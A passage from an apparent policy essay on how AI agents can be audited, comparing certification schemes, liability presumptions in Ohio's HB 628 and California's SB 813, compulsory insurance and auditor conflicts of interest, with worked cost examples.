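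A good score is also little help in judging whether a customer can audit an agent. IBM got 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history, yet Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop its watsonx agents while they run. The index that scored IBM is about how a company builds its models, while a deployer mostly needs to know what the finished agent can do and what it records.

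### Personal agents

Consumers have taken up personal agents quickly. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. OpenAI opened its own personal agents, Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026).

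These figures show that millions of people will connect an agent to their accounts without waiting for an independent audit, but people might still consider audits if they could easily use them to compare products. No major personal agent competes on audits yet, so the best evidence comes from other products.

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2011), Tsai, Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti had people buy goods online with their own credit cards. When the search results showed how well each shop protected privacy, buyers tended to choose the better shops and paid about 60 cents more for items costing around $15. In a British experiment published by Shane Johnson and colleagues in 2020, security labels also made people more willing to buy internet-connected devices and pay more for them, though these choices were hypothetical.

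People protect their privacy much less when doing so is inconvenient or when they are offered a small reward. In *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017) asked MIT students for their friends' email addresses. Offering a free pizza made the students far less likely to protect their friends by entering false addresses.

A simple label might therefore influence consumers a little, if they see it while choosing. Auditability would be harder to sell than security, because security protects the buyer from the start, while a trace helps only after something has gone wrong, and only if somebody reads it. Most people choosing between Muse and Dots will probably care more about which works better with the apps they already use.

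Consumers also have some records without asking for them. If an agent sends an email from the user's account or pays with the user's card, the email should appear in the sent folder and the payment on the bank statement. Neither record would show a spending limit like the one in the running shoes example, so the user would need to save that instruction or get it from the vendor.

The shop's records may be less helpful, because many agents are hard to tell apart from people. Only seven of the 30 agents in the Index publish a stable identifier and network addresses that a website can check, and six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent adds a digital signature to each request, which lets a shop verify where the request came from.

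Shops have more power to change this than individual consumers. Amazon threatened Perplexity with legal action because its Comet browser agent did not identify itself, according to Staufer and colleagues. Amazon has commercial reasons to control which agents use its site, and may not have been thinking of auditability. But if large shops and banks admitted only agents that identified themselves, consumers would get better evidence without having to demand it.

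### Why a common certificate can mean little

A buyer who can't judge an agent's quality has good reason to prefer a certified one. Suppose half of vendors are careful and half are careless. Mistakes by a careful vendor's agent cost a customer an average of $20,000 a year, and mistakes by a careless vendor's agent cost $100,000. A customer who can't tell the vendors apart expects to lose $60,000 a year. If only careful vendors can get a certificate, a certified agent saves the customer $80,000 a year compared with an uncertified one, so its vendor can charge more.

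If the vendors choose their auditors, and the auditors pass nine out of ten careless vendors because they want repeat business, the expected loss with a certified agent rises to about $57,900, barely less than with a vendor picked at random. Customers would still avoid vendors without a certificate, because all of those vendors are careless. Vendors would therefore still need a certificate that is almost worthless to buyers, so its popularity would be poor evidence of its quality.

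Zeltser writes that auditors' promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC 2 reports. AIUC-1 is vulnerable to the same pressure, and no outside body governs it, whereas the American accountants' professional body governs SOC 2. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a vendor to get an AIUC-1 certificate would be that buyers ask for it. If buyers ask only whether a vendor has the certificate and never read the report, auditors have little reason to be strict.

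Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide unusually good evidence that conflicts of interest distort auditors' reports and that this can be fixed. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for a randomly selected group of factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and having other people repeat some of the measurements (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

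The experiment combined several changes, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself. Chimney smoke is also easier to measure twice than an agent's behaviour. Even so, a large buyer of agents could copy parts of the system by choosing the auditor and repeating a few of the tests. The GSA clause already allows the American government to run its own tests.

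## Certification, legal protection and compulsory insurance

An insurer, a regulator and a buyer could all rely on the same audit of an agent. Legislators can encourage this in three main ways: protecting certified systems in court, requiring firms to buy liability insurance, or officially recognising a private standard such as AIUC-1.

### Protection in court for certified systems

Fathom, an American non-profit, has promoted the best-known plan for legal protection. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government sets safety outcomes and licensed private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), check whether AI systems achieve them. Companies volunteer to be checked in return for a trusted mark and more certainty about their liability.

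An Ohio bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, sets out the whole process:

1. An organisation applies to the state's attorney general for a licence. It names the risks it will check, defines an acceptable level for each and explains how it will measure them.
2. The attorney general may license the organisation if it is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate. The licence covers only the named risks.
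3. A developer or deployer asks the IVO to verify a model or application. The bill doesn't oblige anyone to do this.
4. The IVO checks the system against its requirements and continues to monitor it. The company has to report incidents, new risks and major changes.
5. The IVO must withdraw its verification if the company stops cooperating or fails to make the corrections it prescribes.
6. If a verified system injures someone or damages property, and the verification covered that risk, the court presumes that the defendant is not liable.

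An injured person can overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil courts usually apply. The evidence must show that the defendant did something the bill lists, such as acting recklessly, misleading the IVO or concealing a new risk, and that this was a proximate cause of the harm. The list doesn't include ordinary carelessness. The bill doesn't limit the protection to developers, so a deployer that left a powerful token in a file might escape liability because the vendor's agent had a certificate. The IVO could prevent this by making safe token storage a condition of verification.

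A presumption this strong could make logs less valuable to the firm that keeps them. In the earlier lawsuit example, each claim cost a firm without a log $400,000 on average. If the presumption cut the claimant's chance of winning from 40 to 10 per cent, the average cost would be $100,000. Reviewing a log would also cost $100,000, so even a log that always cleared the firm would save it nothing. But the claimant would need the firm's records to prove that the firm had concealed a risk. An IVO could insist on logs, but the bill doesn't mention them.

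The bill also requires the attorney general to revoke an IVO's licence if a system it verified causes a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to prevent, although the attorney general can allow time to fix the problem if the public interest requires it. If an IVO verified 100 agents, each with an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing such a harm, there would be an 87 per cent chance of at least one in the first year. The rule gives IVOs reason to be strict, but also to avoid the riskiest agents.

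### How California weakened its bill

California's Senate Bill 813 originally offered even more protection. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version gave defendants a complete defence if the system was certified, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The committee imagined a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts the cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have recovered anything from the company or the developer.

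In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, but the bill didn't pass that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, planned to try again with a different form of legal protection.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version of the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. That probably adds little because, as a group of consumer lawyers argued in 2025, courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed good safety practices.

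| Proposal | Effect of the certificate or audit in court | What the claimant needs to overcome it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Complete defence | Intentional misconduct | Abandoned |
| SB 813, April 2025 amendment | Presumption that the developer took due care | Admissible evidence to the contrary | Abandoned |
| Ohio HB 628 | Presumption against liability | Clear and convincing evidence of listed misconduct that caused the harm | Not passed |
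| SB 813, final version | The court may take the audit into account | No presumption to overcome | Signed, in effect from January 2027 |

California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations can qualify as IVOs. A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and from then on bars unregistered people from doing audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law obliges PocketOS or Cursor to commission an audit.

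Ohio's bill will probably fail. Trau (2026) reported in November that the state was unlikely to act before the current session closes. Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs and that Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme. A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would create a licence for IVOs.

Illinois made audits compulsory instead of offering legal protection in exchange for them. Its SB 315, which Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists as enacted, applies to companies that develop large AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

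A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would require such audits twice a year. IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that the draft would also shield IVOs from liability. This might attract more auditors, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. Both the Illinois law and the federal draft concern model developers, so they would do little to make a particular deployer's agent auditable.

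### Compulsory liability insurance

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot. In 2020 the Parliament proposed that operators of high-risk AI systems be liable even when they were not careless, and have to insure themselves for up to €2 million for deaths and injuries and €1 million for property damage. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its own proposal on AI liability in 2022, and withdrew that proposal in 2025.

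American proposals have focused on the companies that build the most powerful models. In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for compulsory insurance for dangerous AI systems, and Trout proposed that developers of frontier models should insure against catastrophes much as nuclear plant operators do. Either mandate could cover Anthropic, but not a car rental software company that uses a coding agent.

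Car insurance is the closest model for deployers. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry a modest amount of liability cover, and insurers can charge bad drivers more. If no insurer will accept a driver voluntarily, a state scheme usually shares such drivers out among insurers. Britain adapted its system for automated cars in 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim avoids a technical dispute, and the insurer has a strong reason to want the car's records.

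American nuclear plants have two layers of compulsory cover. The operator buys $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others. Trout and colleagues suggest a similar mutual insurance scheme for frontier developers. That might work for a handful of companies, but thousands of small deployers could not realistically inspect one another.

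### Why insurers need freedom to price or refuse

Compulsory insurance partly solves adverse selection, because careful firms can't drop their coverage when the price is too high. It may also encourage audits, depending on what insurers are allowed to do.

The careful and careless firms from the insurance example had expected losses of $20,000 and $100,000 a year. If both must buy cover and insurers can charge what they like, the careful firm could save up to $80,000 a year by proving that it is careful. If the law instead makes insurers accept everyone at $60,000, an audit saves the careful firm nothing and gives the careless firm no reason to improve. Letting insurers refuse customers could also give firms a reason to prove they are careful, even if premiums are capped. With a cap of $40,000, insurers would accept only firms that proved their expected losses were lower than that, and the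 careless firm would have to improve or stop using the agent.

Petrol stations provide good evidence that it matters whether insurers can set their own prices. American owners of underground fuel tanks must show that they can pay for leaks, and many states set up funds that charged owners the same whatever condition their tanks were in. Michigan replaced its fund with private insurance, which cost more for old, leak-prone tanks. The economists Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 per cent. However, insurers could judge a tank's risk by its age and construction, and they have no equally simple way to judge an AI agent's.

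A mandate would not end the soft market either. Firms would still look for the insurer that asked the fewest questions, perhaps more eagerly because they would have to buy insurance. The law would also have to specify what the policy must cover, or a firm could comply by buying a cheap one that excludes AI.

If no insurer will offer the required cover, the mandate becomes a ban. In the earlier example of a shared model, a deployer that had to insure would pay the $69,000 premium or stop using agents. If insurers refused to cover failures of the model at any price, every deployer would have to stop. Something similar happened without a mandate after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover. According to Trout and colleagues, this froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress responded in 2002 by requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover, with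 the government sharing the largest losses.

The government could make the same promise for AI, but an insurer that expects taxpayers to pay for most of a disaster has less reason to inspect its customers. A better start would be to require a low level of cover that insurers are willing to sell, only for a narrow group such as agents that move other people's money, and to reserve public money for catastrophes. Even that seems premature while so many insurers are filing exclusions.

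### Official recognition of private standards

A government can give a private standard much of the force of law by naming it in guidance or in its purchasing rules. Trout and colleagues recommend both and suggest that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a possible minimum for insurability. Vendors would then need certification to sell to banks, public bodies and insured firms, much as makers of electrical goods came to need the UL mark.

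Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses that follow one of several listed data security frameworks a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches, without requiring an outside audit. Under California's SB 813, the state must consider existing standards when it sets its criteria for IVOs and, where practicable, accept audits that a firm has already obtained for similar purposes, which might one day include AIUC-1 audits.

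If regulators recognised a standard, its weaknesses would spread along with its strengths. The Australian regulator APRA wants banks to obtain auditability from their suppliers. If APRA accepted AIUC-1 as proof of that auditability, a supplier could comply without adopting the standard's optional controls, such as full traces and tamper-evident logs. A regulator could avoid this problem by making those controls compulsory when it recognises the standard.

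### Objections to certification

Critics think governments may fix a standard before anyone knows what works. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) argues that a state scheme could favour particular methods while auditing is still developing. OpenAI is a member of the alliance but supported the law. Supporters reply that this is why expert bodies, not statutes, should set the details. Ohio's bill lets an IVO change its tests as soon as it notifies the attorney general, who has six months to object. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that adequate tests don't exist yet and that private verifiers could help develop them quickly. The supporters' reply defends Ohio's bill better than California's law, because California dropped its planned standards commission two weeks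 before the governor signed the bill.

An audit may also examine a firm's paperwork without establishing what its agent does. The Senate committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, and SB 813 defines a covered audit as an assessment of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. Proponents want IVOs to measure outcomes instead, and Ohio's bill requires them to set targets and keep monitoring. Measuring outcomes would be an improvement if the measurements were reliable, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls such evaluations notoriously difficult to construct.

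Deciding who pays the auditor is a harder problem. The Senate committee expected competing certifiers to lower their standards to attract clients. California's SB 813 would let an IVO charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a company that dislikes one year's result could hire a different IVO the next year. The Gujarat experiment prevented this by assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally, but neither SB 813 nor Ohio's bill does so. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic has proposed public or pooled funding for evaluators of advanced models.

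Fathom compares AI auditing with financial auditing, which gained shared standards and clearer liability after the Enron scandal. However, Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that a financial auditor examines a fixed set of books. The Senate committee noted that Fathom hoped to become a certifier itself. Fathom says it takes no money from corporations.

Certification tends to favour large firms because much of the cost doesn't depend on a firm's size. A $25,000 certificate costs 1.25 per cent of a $2 million turnover, but only 0.00125 per cent of a $2 billion turnover. Supporters point out that SB 813 is voluntary and tries to avoid duplicate audits, and Illinois exempts smaller developers entirely. The Business Software Alliance doubts that audits will stay voluntary, because firms may feel they need one in case a court asks whether they were audited. It wanted the law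 to say that the lack of an audit can't be used to prove negligence. The final text says only that failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

The most serious objection is that a company could pay for a certificate and gain immunity. Supporters argued in 2025 that legal clarity would encourage companies to meet high standards and help the public trust AI. That might justify a presumption in the company's favor that contrary evidence can overcome, but it is a poor argument for excusing ordinary carelessness, because a certificate describes how a system performed when somebody checked it. California's legislators apparently accepted much of the criticism, but the law they passed gives firms far less reason to seek an audit.

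### How the pressures can weaken one another

An insurer that excludes AI from a policy has no reason to inspect the policyholder's traces, even if a law guarantees that they are complete. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* therefore proposes that insurers make good risk management a condition of full cover instead of excluding AI. A buyer that asks only whether a supplier has liability insurance will accept a policy that excludes AI, perhaps without noticing.

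Legal protection can weaken insurance too. Suppose that both firms in the insurance example obtain certificates, all their losses are claims by other people, and the resulting presumption defeats three-quarters of those claims. The careless firm's expected loss falls from $100,000 to $25,000 and the careful firm's from $20,000 to $5,000. A firm that proves to an insurer that it is careful now saves at most $20,000 instead of $80,000, and the people its agent harms bear most of the losses. If the firms also had to buy liability insurance, the policies would rarely pay out.

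A certificate can also lead everyone to rely on the same weak check. For example, an auditor might approve a vendor's logging control after seeing a screenshot of the code. An insurer then accepts the vendor because it has a certificate, a bank buys the vendor's agent because the vendor is insured, and the bank's supervisor may be satisfied because the product is certified and insured. An insurer that tested even a few agents itself would give the others some independent evidence, but it would have to pay for the tests, while its competitors could rely on the certificate for free.
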